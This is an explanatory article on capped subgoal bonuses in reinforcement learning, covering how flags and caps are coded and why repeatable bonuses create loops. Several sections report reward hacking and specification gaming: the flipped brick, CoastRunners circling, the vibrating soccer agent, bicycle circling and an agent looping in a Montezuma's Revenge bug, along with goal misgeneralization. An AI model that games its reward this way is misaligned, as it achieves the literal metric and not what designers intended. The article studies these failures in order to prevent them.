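# Capped subgoal bonuses in reinforcement learning and how they change what an agent learns to do

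## Rewards, episodes and subgoals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, computed after every action by code that a human designer writes. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, which makes learning slow or hopeless, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress along the way. One of these is a capped subgoal bonus, a fixed reward $b$ that the agent can earn at most once per attempt for reaching an intermediate event or state (a subgoal). The bonus can help the agent learn a task it would otherwise never learn. It can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, and then the agent may learn something other than the task.

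### The key, the door and the exit

In one example task, a wall with a locked door divides a small grid of squares. The agent and a key start on one side, and the exit is on the other. The agent has to fetch the key, open the door and reach the exit, in that order. The standard version of this task is part of MiniGrid, a library of small grid worlds, and its reference page is Farama Foundation's *Door Key*.

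A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the agent stands and which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. It has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. If the description left out whether the agent is carrying the key, two situations could look identical and yet respond differently to an attempt on the door. (What the agent sees can be less than the state. In the standard version it sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid.)

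An *action* is what the agent does at one step. The standard version has seven actions, two of which have no function in this task. The other five are turning left, turning right, moving forward, picking up an object and toggling the door. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy based on experience. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends when the agent reaches the exit or runs out of steps, and the next episode starts afresh.

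The *reward* in the standard version is zero for failure and 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for success. With 100 steps allowed, an agent that reaches the goal at step 20 gets 0.82, and one that reaches it on the last step gets 0.1. The agent gets no reward for the key or the door. $R_T$ is the reward at the goal, where $T$ is the step at which the agent reaches it. The arithmetic is simpler if we set $R_T = 1$ and account for speed separately.

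That something is usually the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards after discounting:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

A smaller version of the task can be solved in three actions: pick up the key, unlock the door and step onto the exit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. An agent that wastes two steps reaches the exit at step 5 and gets a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With $\gamma = 1$, both agents would get a return of 1, so finishing faster would not increase the return.

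Grids can vary between episodes and policies can be random, so policies are compared by their average return. $J$ is the *expected return* under the reward that defines the task, without any bonus. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return, and there may be more than one. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. In the three-step task, under the optimal policy, the start has value 0.81, holding the key in front of the locked door has value 0.9, and standing before the exit with the door open has value 1. The values rise on the way to the exit even though the first two rewards are zero. An agent that already had these values would need no bonus to fetch the key, but it can learn them only from episodes in which it reaches the exit.

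### Why the exit's reward may never arrive

Researchers call a reward *sparse* when it is zero at nearly every step. A new agent acts more or less at random, and every failed episode returns 0, whether the agent stayed in a corner or was one step from the exit when time ran out. The agent therefore has nothing to learn from until its first success.

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) gives a worked example in which the states form a chain of length $N$, the wrong action at any point ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. An agent that picks between two actions at random reaches the end with probability $2^{-(N-1)}$, so it needs $2^{N-1}$ episodes on average to get its first reward. That is 1,024 episodes for a chain of 11 states and over a million for a chain of 21.

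The grid is easier than the chain in one way, because a wrong turn only wastes time, but it is harder in another. According to *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), the pick-up action does something only in the very few states where the agent stands correctly in front of the key, and the action that opens the door works in a single state. A common exploration method, ε-greedy, has the agent take the action it currently rates best or, with a small probability ε, a random one. This helps little here. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such methods have little chance of finding a long, specific path to the reward in reasonable time, and the agent may settle into a familiar routine that earns nothing.

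Rewarding subgoals helps because the agent can learn a long task one step at a time. In an invented example, a random agent picks up the key in one episode out of 20, opens the door one time in 20 when it has the key, and finds the exit one time in 20 when the door is open. It therefore succeeds in one episode out of 8,000. If it also gets a bonus for the key and another for the door, it receives its first reward after about 20 episodes. Once it fetches the key reliably, it will open the door after about 20 more, and once it does that reliably, it will find the exit after another 20 or so. The bonuses replace a product of waiting times with something closer to a sum. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the repetitions that learning takes and assumes that the subgoals lie on the way to the exit.

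St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) add subgoal bonuses to the key-and-door task in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*. They describe rewarding subgoals as a common trick. Their agent gets 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the exit. (It also gets 0.01 for each square it moves closer to its next subgoal and loses 0.01 for each square it moves away.) The total cap, $C$, is the sum of all subgoal bonuses the agent can get in one episode. Here $C = 0.6$, because the agent has no action for dropping the key or relocking the door and so can get each bonus only once. In environments where an agent can repeat a subgoal, the designer has to code a once-per-episode rule. Ignoring the distance rewards, the return of the three-step episode rises from 0.81 to 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.37.

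Some experiments give no bonus for subgoals such as the key or the door, including those in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the key-and-door grids in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). The first paper presumably omits the bonus to keep the task difficult, because it studies intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself, for instance for reaching states it has rarely seen. A bonus of 0.2 for the key would remove much of the problem that intrinsic rewards are supposed to solve.

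### Three senses of "objective"

When people say that a bonus changes "the objective the agent learns", they can mean at least three things. These meanings are worth separating because evidence about one is often weak evidence about another.

The *specified objective* is $J$, the expected return under the reward that defines the task. In the running example, maximizing $J$ means getting out quickly.

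The reward that the designer uses in training includes the bonuses. With $\gamma = 1$, an agent that fetches the key, unlocks the door and then wanders until time runs out scores 0 under the specified objective, the same as an agent that never moves. Under the St-Arnaud reward (again without the distance rewards), it scores 0.6. This difference is deliberate, because it gives an untrained agent something to learn from. An agent that goes on to the exit scores 1.6, so both rewards rank the full solution first in this small case. Problems arise when the training reward ranks some other policy first.

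Finally, there is the goal the trained agent pursues in situations unlike those in training. No one writes this goal down, so researchers infer it from the agent's behaviour. It can differ from the training reward even when the designer has added no bonus.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on a game called Keys and Chests, in which opening a chest uses up a key. The agent earned reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested in levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

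The agent therefore behaved as if it had been rewarded for collecting keys, although it had not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) expresses this as a second, hypothetical reward, given for keys as well as chests. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent maximising this hypothetical reward would still open chests, so the two rewards are hard to tell apart from behaviour. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the two rewards lead to different behaviour, because the hypothetical one favours long detours for surplus keys. The researchers never trained on the hypothetical reward. A designer who adds a key bonus does train on a similar reward, although a bonus capped at one key would add nothing for the second.

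What an agent learns to do depends on the range of training situations as well as the reward. CoinRun is a platform game in which the coin normally sits at the far right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained on normal levels ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. When the coin instead appeared at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to go for the coin wherever it was. In both cases, the reward was for collecting the coin.

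"Pursues" may be too strong a word. These are small games, and "collect as many keys as possible" is the researchers' summary of what the agent did. Its behavior around the inventory display suggests something cruder than a goal, perhaps a tendency to head for anything that looks like a key. Still, the experiments show that the reward code, which specifies what the agent was rewarded for in training, is not enough to predict what it will do in a new kind of level. That has to be tested by running the agent in one.

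### The chess warning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, advise against rewarding subgoals. They write that a chess program should get its reward for winning, not for taking the opponent's pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If it got reward for captures, it might find a way to capture pieces even if it lost the game. They argue that the reward should convey what the designer wants, and that hints about how to achieve it belong elsewhere.

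Sutton and Barto suggest that the designer can instead leave the reward alone and start the agent off with a guess at the values of states. In the three-step task, the designer would set the initial value of holding the key to about 0.9. Experience can correct a poor guess, whereas a misplaced bonus keeps rewarding the agent until the designer removes it. Sutton and Barto admit that even a good guess is not guaranteed to speed up learning. The designer also needs a sensible value for every state the agent might visit, while a bonus needs only a test for one event.

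Despite their chess example, Sutton and Barto don't rule out training an agent on a reward that differs from the real goal. They recommend a technique from animal training, in which the trainer starts with an easy reward and gradually moves it towards the real one. They also report experiments in which an agent with limited time or computing power got closer to the designer's goal when its reward differed from that goal than when the two matched.

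Sutton and Barto's warning about rewarding subgoals does not address the size of the bonus. In chess, the number of captures is already capped, because the opponent has only fifteen pieces that can be taken. Suppose a win is worth 1 and so is each capture. A program that takes ten pieces and loses scores 10, while one that takes two pieces and wins scores 3, so the warning is clearly right. If each capture is worth only 0.01, the loser scores 0.10 and the winner 1.02. The program might still play a slightly worse move to win a pawn, but it cannot score more by giving up a win. Sutton and Barto do not say where between these two cases a bonus becomes dangerous, or what changes if the program can collect the same bonus repeatedly. Their example also does not cover potential-based shaping, a way of adding rewards that provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

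## How a capped subgoal bonus is built

If an agent can repeat a subgoal, for instance by putting a key down and picking it up again, the designer has to write the cap into the reward code.

That takes four parts. The *trigger* is the test that decides whether the agent has reached the subgoal. The size of the bonus is $b$. The *flag* is a stored bit that records whether the agent has already had the bonus in this episode, and the *reset* clears the flag when a new episode starts. With several subgoals, the code looks like this:

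```
at the start of each episode:
    for each subgoal i:
        flag[i] = 0

after each step:
    reward = task_reward
    for each subgoal i:
        if trigger[i] fires and flag[i] == 0:
            reward = reward + b[i]
            flag[i] = 1
```

However often the triggers fire, the bonuses in one episode can't add up to more than the total cap $C$.

The reward function needs a place to store the flags between steps. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for small grid tasks such as the key and the door. Each function receives the latest step and a dictionary that keeps its contents during an episode and resets between episodes. Without the dictionary, the function would have only the latest step, which is not enough to distinguish a first pick-up from a tenth.

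A trigger can test for a situation (the agent is carrying the key) or for a change (it wasn't carrying the key one step ago and now it is). With a flag in place, the two tests usually give the same bonus, but they can differ when an episode starts in the middle of the task. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another, and in some experiments they started episodes with the brick already in the gripper. In such episodes, a situation test would give a one-time grasping bonus on the first step, even though the agent hadn't done the grasping. The designer can avoid this by testing for the change, or by starting such episodes with the flag already at 1.

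The reset can go wrong in at least three ways. If the code never clears the flags, the agent gets each bonus only once in all of training, which is hardly better than no bonus. If the code clears them whenever a game character loses a life, the agent can earn the bonus again by dying. Training often runs many copies of the environment in parallel, and if the copies share one set of flags, the first agent to reach the key stops the others from earning that bonus.

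The size of the bonus affects how quickly the agent learns. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) tested this on a small Pac-Man game, in which the player wins by eating every food pellet before a ghost catches it. A win was worth 10 and a loss −10. After 1,000 training episodes, the agent won 0.6% of games with no reward for pellets, 78.0% with a reward of 1 per pellet and 93.6% with a reward of 10. After 2,500 episodes, these figures were 96.0%, 98.4% and 97.9%, so the size made little difference by then. Pac-Man is a favourable case, though, because the player wins by eating all the pellets, whereas capturing pieces in chess does not in itself win the game.

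### When the agent cannot see its flags

A capped bonus makes the reward depend on history. Suppose the agent is standing in front of the key with empty hands, in a version of the task where it can drop things. Picking up the key earns 0.2 the first time and nothing after that. The positions of the agent, the key and the door are the same in both cases, so they no longer determine the reward.

Most reinforcement-learning methods assume the *Markov property*, which means that the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. The designer can restore it by adding the flags to the state. Let $f_i$ be the flag for subgoal $i$, and let $g_i$ be 1 if its trigger fires on the latest step and 0 if not. If $r$ is the task reward, the training reward and the new value of each flag are

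$$\tilde r = r + \sum_i b_i\,(1 - f_i)\,g_i, \qquad f_i' = \max(f_i, g_i).$$

Everything on the right-hand sides now comes from the enlarged state or the latest step. Adding $n$ flags can multiply the number of states by up to $2^n$, but the real increase is often much smaller because many combinations can't occur. For example, if the agent can't drop the key, it never carries the key while the key flag is 0.

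Suppose the flags exist but the agent can't see them. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor of three squares. The left square is a checkpoint that gives a reward of 0.2 once, and the right square is the exit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that sees the flag can go left from the middle square when the flag is 0 and right when it is 1. It reaches the checkpoint at step 1 and the exit at step 3, for a return of 0.2 + 0.81 = 1.01. An agent that sees only its own square, has no memory and doesn't act at random must make the same move every time it is in the middle. If it always goes left, it moves back and forth until time runs out and scores 0.2. If it always goes right, it scores 1 and never visits the checkpoint.

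Hiding the flag is a bad way to prevent detours, since the agent could equally well end up shuttling instead. It might help in this example, though. The agent that sees the flag earns slightly more training reward (1.01 against 1), but its return under the specified objective is only 0.81 because it reaches the exit two steps late.

The agent's value estimates also become less accurate. If half of its pick-ups from a given position are first pick-ups, it learns that a pick-up there earns 0.1 on average, which is too low for the first pick-up and too high for later ones.

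The designer can pass the flags to the agent as extra inputs or give the agent a memory, such as a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next. Memory is less reliable because the agent has to learn what to remember. Often neither is necessary because the agent can already observe the same information, such as whether a door is open.

### Bonuses on the way to a Minecraft diamond

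In Minecraft, a building and survival game, a player who wants a diamond normally has to collect logs, make planks and sticks, build a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, dig cobblestone, and work up through stone tools and a furnace to an iron pickaxe. An agent that acts at random will almost never get that far. Several research projects have therefore rewarded the agent for obtaining the items along the way, but they designed the bonuses quite differently.

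The MineRL competition, which Guss and colleagues launched in 2019, used one flag per item. The first log in an episode was worth 1, the first planks 2, the first stick and the first crafting table 4 each, and the wooden pickaxe 8. Cobblestone was worth 16, the furnace and the stone pickaxe 32 each, iron ore 64, an iron ingot 128 and the iron pickaxe 256. The diamond was worth 1,024. That makes $C = 547$ and $R_T = 1{,}024$. (A second version of the task paid for every copy of an item and so had no cap.)

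DreamerV3, an agent described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023), received a reward of 1 for each of the same twelve items, again only once per episode. Here $C = 11$ and $R_T = 1$, so an agent that makes the iron pickaxe and never looks for a diamond already has eleven-twelfths of the undiscounted reward. The iron pickaxe is hard to get without the other ten items, so the bonuses mostly lead the agent toward the diamond, but finding the diamond adds little reward.

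DreamerV3 is also an example of an agent that has access to its flags. Its inputs include the largest number of each item it has held so far in the episode. These maximums show which bonuses it has already received, even for items it has since used up.

A bonus for only the first iron ingot gives the agent no reason to collect the other two it needs for an iron pickaxe. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used quotas to address this in *Video PreTraining*. Their agent, which was trying to make a diamond pickaxe from three diamonds, got a reward of 1/8 for each of the first 8 logs, 1/20 for each of the first 20 planks and 4/3 for each of the first 3 iron ingots. Rewards for diamonds and diamond pickaxes had no limit.

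In code, a quota replaces the flag with a counter, and the designer has to decide what it counts. If the counter goes up with every pick-up, an agent can fill a quota of 8 logs by repeatedly dropping and picking up the same log. If it records the largest number of logs held at once, as in DreamerV3's inputs, the agent has to collect 8. Both counters cap the total bonus at the same amount, but with the first, the agent may learn to keep picking up one log instead of collecting more.

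### Enforced order and one-way subgoals

With separate flags, the agent can collect the bonuses in any order. A designer who wants a fixed order can give the bonus for subgoal $i$ only if the flags of all earlier subgoals are 1. This prevents the agent from getting a late bonus by accident, and it reduces the possible flag combinations from $2^n$ to $n + 1$. For the eleven items before the diamond, that is 12 combinations instead of 2,048. But an agent that finds a legitimate shortcut past one subgoal gets no bonus for any of the later ones.

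Robotics researchers have also ranked stages without using flags. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a robot has to place a red object on a blue one in five stages: grasp, lift, hover, stack and leave. Each stage has a score between 0 and 1. At every step, the code finds the most advanced stage scoring above 0.1, adds that score to the number of earlier stages, and divides by five. A robot holding the object above its target gets $(2 + R_{\text{hover}})/5$, where $R_{\text{hover}}$ is the score for the hover stage. If it drops the object, its reward falls. The reward depends only on the current state, so it preserves the Markov property, but the robot receives it at every step, with no cap on how many times.

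The flag is unnecessary when the agent can visit a subgoal at most once in an episode. Zhai and colleagues call such a subgoal *one-way*. In their notation, the distance from the subgoal state back to itself is infinite. For example, once Pac-Man has eaten a pellet, he can't return to any state in which that pellet was still there. A square in an ordinary maze is not one-way, because the agent can leave and come back.

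Zhai and colleagues also count the key in the key-and-door task as one-way, because the agent keeps it for the rest of the episode. But MiniGrid has an action for dropping objects, and in a task where that action works, the key would need a flag. Flags can make any subgoal one-way in the formal sense, because the event "reached for the first time on this step" can happen only once per episode. Zhai and colleagues prove that rewarding one-way subgoals can speed up learning, though the agent sometimes learns a longer route.

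Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, has both kinds of subgoal. Towers guard the way into each base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists the many rewards used to train OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions in 2019. Winning was worth 5. Destroying a tower was worth 2.25 in the outermost row, 3 in the second and 4.5 in the third. Two-thirds of each tower reward came gradually as the tower lost health, and the rest came when it fell. A fallen tower stays down, so no flag is needed to stop the system from collecting the final third twice.

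The same list gave 0.006 for each unit of gold and 0.002 for each point of experience, and players earn both throughout the game. These amounts look tiny next to a tower, but 375 gold is already worth as much as an outermost tower, and 10,000 gold comes to 60, twelve times the reward for winning. A small size per payment therefore says little about the total when nothing limits the number of payments. (Agents that go round in circles to collect a repeatable bonus are the subject of the next section.)

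A cap differs from *clipping*, which limits the size of each single reward. DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, for example, was trained with every positive reward set to 1 and every negative one set to −1. Suppose an agent earns 0.2 each time it picks up a key, and it picks up and drops the key 50 times in one episode. Clipping rewards above 1 down to 1 changes nothing, so the agent collects 10. With a once-per-episode flag, it collects only 0.2. Clipping can also erase differences in value between subgoals, which a flag doesn't do. If the MineRL rewards were clipped as in the Atari agent, a log would be worth as much as a diamond.

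### The flipped brick

Popov and colleagues' stacking task is a well-known case of a trigger that fired without the subgoal. Their reward had up to three fixed parts: 0.125 when the fingers were close to the first brick, 0.25 when the arm had grasped it and 1 when the bricks were stacked. They report that policies with a mean return above 100 reliably stacked the bricks in 150-step episodes. The three parts would total only 1.375 if each were given once, so the code must have given them at every step on which their conditions held. The reward was therefore not a capped bonus, but its trigger serves the same purpose as the trigger in one.

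The bonuses were needed. With only the reward for stacking, the agents learned nothing. With a reward for grasping as well, they slowly learned to grasp, and the reward for reaching made this faster but didn't get them any further. The agents learned the full task only when Popov and colleagues also added rewards that grew smoothly as the arm got closer to the brick and the brick got closer to its destination. (In other experiments, starting some episodes partway through the task also helped.)

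To detect a grasp, the code checked whether the brick was at least 3 cm above the table. Popov and colleagues reasoned that this was possible only if the arm was holding it. During the design work, however, they mistakenly calculated the grasping reward from the brick's underside. An agent found that it could earn the reward by flipping the brick over, which put the underside on top.

DeepMind (2020) made the case famous in a blog post on "specification gaming", its term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The post describes a reward for the height of the brick's underside, which sounds as if more height meant more reward. A reader of Krakovna's LessWrong copy, *Specification gaming*, asked why the robot didn't then place the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the underside further.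 A co-author replied that the reward was a fixed amount for getting the underside above 3 cm. Flipping the brick on the table already earned the full amount, so doing anything harder would have earned no more of this reward.

With a once-per-episode flag, the agent could have earned the 0.25 bonus for the flip only once, instead of at every step for the rest of the episode. But the trigger would still have fired on the flip and set the flag, so a real grasp later in the same episode would have earned no bonus.

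The better remedy is to measure the subgoal more directly. *Beyond Pick-and-Place* uses a grasp sensor for part of its grasping score. Its stacking score is zero unless the red object is within 3 cm of the blue one horizontally and 3 to 5 cm above it, so lifting or tipping the red object elsewhere on the table doesn't count. This test is harder to satisfy by accident, but it requires the designer to know where both objects are.

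Popov and colleagues report two other failures from the same design work. In one, the agent learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The trigger correctly detected that the arm was holding the brick, but the subgoal was too loosely defined. In the other, the agent kept hold of the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. A one-time bonus avoids this second problem because an agent that has already received it loses no grasping reward by letting go.

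Triggers can also fail because of simple coding errors. When Wang and colleagues asked a language model for reward code with only a basic description of the task, the code sometimes used the wrong numbers for actions or looked up information that the environment didn't provide. A trigger with the wrong action number may reward turning left instead of picking up the key. With a complete description, all the functions passed automatic checks for undocumented fields and invalid action numbers. Those checks would not have caught the flipped brick, because that code was valid but measured the wrong thing.

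### The key that came back

A flag is necessary when an event that the designer thought could happen only once can happen again. The best-known example comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player crosses a series of chambers and collects keys and jewels. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, so Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, started the agent near the end of a recorded human game and gradually moved the starting point back to the beginning. The trained agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording. A little over four minutes into the video of its game, a key it had already taken reappeared, and the agent used it to continue in a way the human player had not.

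People often retell this as an agent exploiting a bug. That account comes from the notes on the code, *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration*, which accompanied OpenAI's July 2018 blog post announcing the result, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*. According to the notes, the cause was a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the old console. In their December paper, however, Salimans and Chen call the reappearing key a feature of the game that they hadn't known about.

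*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) supports the later account. The key in the first room reappears after a while, and some levels require the player to use it more than once. Some of the paper's highest-scoring agents learned to go back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappeared, which was good play within the game's rules and could be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms.

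The same researchers also found a bug, which they describe as previously undocumented. In one room, an agent carrying a key can jump off a rope towards a platform where a skull rolls about. When it touches the platform, the game takes the key and gives a reward. Each jump uses up a key, but the first room keeps supplying new ones, so the agent could repeat the trick forever and never leave the level. The researchers added a check that compares screen images whenever a reward arrives. If the agent is in that room and has just jumped off the rope, the program marks the attempt as dead and replaces it with a copy of a better one.

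If the bonus for the key had been capped with one flag for "has picked up the first room's key", the agent could not have earned it repeatedly by waiting for the key to reappear, though the game's own rewards would be unaffected. But the flag would also have withheld the bonus for a second pick-up, which some levels require, so a quota or a reset at the start of each level might fit better. The cap would also fail if the code kept a list of key objects that had already earned a bonus and the game created a new object each time the key reappeared, because every new key would earn the bonus again.

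An event that looks final to the designer may not be final in the game's code. In *Go-Explore* (2019), another project on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the search program found a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse", which lets the player stay indefinitely in a room the game should move them out of. In 51 of the 57 runs that completed the first level, the best-scoring route exploited the bug, and the researchers had to filter out those routes before training an agent on the rest.

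## What happens when a bonus can be collected repeatedly

If an agent can collect the same bonus over and over, it may score more by doing that than by finishing the task. Finishing usually ends the episode, so the agent gives up every bonus it could still have collected.

### What a loop is worth

Suppose the agent can pick up a key, drop it and pick it up again, and each pick-up earns $b$. One round takes $k$ steps, and the first bonus comes on the next step. The value $V$ of going round forever is

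$$V = b + \gamma^{k} b + \gamma^{2k} b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma^{k}}.$$

After the first bonus, the remaining bonuses form the same stream delayed by $k$ steps, so $V = b + \gamma^k V$. Solving for $V$ gives the closed form.

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $k = 10$ and $b = 1$, the loop is worth about 10.5, while a goal reward of 10 is worth only 10 even if the agent can collect it on the next step. The agent therefore does better by never finishing, even though each bonus is only a tenth of the goal reward.

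The loop is even more attractive relative to the exit when the exit is further away. At a distance of $d$ steps, the goal reward is worth $\gamma^{d-1}R_T$, which for 20 steps is about 8.3 instead of 10. The loop's value also depends on how soon the agent can collect the first bonus. If the agent has just picked up the key and needs the full ten steps to earn the next bonus, the loop is worth about 9.6, so the agent should take an immediate goal reward of 10.

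The value of the loop depends heavily on the discount factor and the length of a round. For $b = 1$ it is:

| | $k = 1$ | $k = 10$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| $\gamma = 0.99$ | 100 | 10.5 | 1.6 |
| $\gamma = 0.999$ | 1,000 | 100 | 10.5 |

For short loops and $\gamma$ close to 1, a loop's value is roughly the average bonus per step, $b/k$, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. A designer might raise $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the agent gives more weight to a distant exit, but this also makes a ten-step loop almost ten times as valuable. If a flag limited the bonus to once per episode, every entry in the table would be 1.

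You might expect the agent to go round a few times and then leave. Without a time limit, it has no reason to. Let $G$ be the return from leaving for the exit now, just after a bonus. One more round before leaving gives $\gamma^{k-1}b + \gamma^k G$, which is more than $G$ exactly when

$$\frac{\gamma^{k-1}b}{1-\gamma^k} > G.$$

The left side is the value of repeating the loop forever from that point. If one more round is worth it, so is every later round, because the agent ends each round in the same situation.

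If the episode has a time limit, an agent that can observe the time remaining could loop until it has just long enough to reach the exit, and so collect both the repeated bonuses and the exit reward. But an agent that has spent most of its training in the loop may never have learned the way to the exit.

### An agent that never leaves

Zhai and colleagues give a minimal example with $R_T = 10$, $b = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. One square of a small grid gives the bonus every time the agent arrives there, and walking into the adjacent wall counts as arriving again. Each round of collecting the bonus therefore takes one step. Staying there is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, while the exit is worth at most 10.

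The example uses synchronous value iteration, which repeatedly updates the estimated value of every state at once. After the first update, an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value stays on the bonus square, and no later update changes that. More computation doesn't help because staying is the best policy under this reward.

Zhai and colleagues recommend keeping bonuses for repeatable subgoals small relative to the goal reward. According to the loop formula, if the agent can collect a bonus on every step and the exit is one step away, staying is better whenever $b > (1-\gamma)R_T$. For a goal reward of 10, the limit on the bonus is 1 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The limit is lower if the exit is further away.

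They also cite Dota 2's small rewards for gold and experience as consistent with this advice, but the reward for 10,000 gold is twelve times the reward for a win.

A flag would let the agent in the grid example collect the 100 only once, after which only the exit would be left to earn. But the agent would still weigh the bonus far too heavily, and would prefer the bonus square to the exit even if the square were 21 steps further away.

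The same infinite sum appears in one of Zhai and colleagues' proofs about one-way subgoals, which the agent can reach at most once. They want to show that an agent close enough to the exit will go straight to it, so they need an upper limit on what it could earn by chasing subgoals instead. They assume that subgoals are at least $h$ steps apart. In one of their two cases, they also treat the supply as endless, which gives a limit of $b/(1-\gamma^h)$, counted from the first bonus. An agent can earn that much from a repeatable subgoal, but not from one-way subgoals, because they run out.

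### Going in circles

The best-known loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Early experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles near the start.

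The bicycle earns reward as it approaches the goal on one half of each circle and receives no penalty as it moves away on the other half. Each lap therefore adds to the return, even though the bicycle ends up where it started. The agent can also keep earning reward this way without ever learning to ride far in one direction.

A once-per-episode flag would have stopped the circling, but it would have rewarded only the first movement towards the goal and left the agent without guidance for the rest of the 1,000 metres. A more useful cap rewards the agent only when the bicycle gets closer to the goal than it has been at any earlier point in the episode. A second lap then earns nothing, and the total can't exceed the reward for covering the starting distance once. On open ground this causes little distortion because the direct route is also the best one. If a river were in the way, however, the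 agent could earn reward by riding up to the bank before it looked for a bridge.

Wang and colleagues found a similar loop in the larger, 8-by-8 version of the key-and-door task. One reward function written by a language model gave the agent 0.02 for every forward action. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task in only about 5% of episodes.

Wang and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0.99$. In the tightest possible circle, the agent alternates a step forward with a turn, so it earns 0.02 every two steps. Ignoring the time limit, that loop has a discounted return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99²), or about 1.005, which is slightly more than the exit's maximum reward of almost 1. A wider circle is worth more because the agent spends a smaller share of its steps turning. The agent also gets the circling reward from its first few steps, whereas it has to find the key, the door and the exit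 before it learns that the exit gives any reward.

The success rate of 5% is not lower than what agents achieved without any added reward, which was 2.3% on average over ten training runs. So this reward didn't ruin an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. It used up the training on a behaviour that had nothing to do with the task, while agents with hand-written rewards solved the same task in every one of the final 100 episodes. (The 5% comes from a single generated function, so I wouldn't read anything into the gap between 5% and 2.3%.)

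Wang and colleagues call this *reward flooding*: rewards for individual steps pile up until they hide the reward for completing the task. With a flag, the first forward action would earn 0.02 and the rest nothing. The agent would no longer gain from circling, and the bonus would cause almost no distortion, but it would also provide almost no help. The success rate would probably fall back to around 2%.

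### Touching the ball and hitting the targets

In the bicycle and forward-step cases, the designer rewarded movement. Agents can also exploit rewards for separate events, which look more like subgoals. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) recounts how David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing agent for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

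Here $k$ can be as small as one or two steps, close to the worst column in the table above. A goal would need a very large reward to outweigh the repeated bonuses, and scoring also requires moving the ball away.

Giving the bonus only for the first touch in each episode would have stopped the vibrating. But the agent would still have had a reason to run to the ball at the start, even when a teammate was better placed to get it. The bonus would also no longer be a good measure of possession, because a team needs to keep the ball or win it back many times in a match. The designer could reset the flag whenever the opponents touch the ball, so that the agent earns the bonus again for each recovery. But then the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by giving the ball away and taking it back, which is a new loop with a larger $k$.

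The most often cited case is the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in a 2016 OpenAI blog post, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. Players normally try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the training reward.

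The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets over and over, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

Unlike in the other cases, the score was the whole reward, with no separate reward for finishing. When finishing earns nothing itself, even a slow loop with small rewards can beat it, provided the loop yields more than the targets further along the course. Making $b$ smaller would have changed nothing, since there was no $R_T$ to weigh it against.

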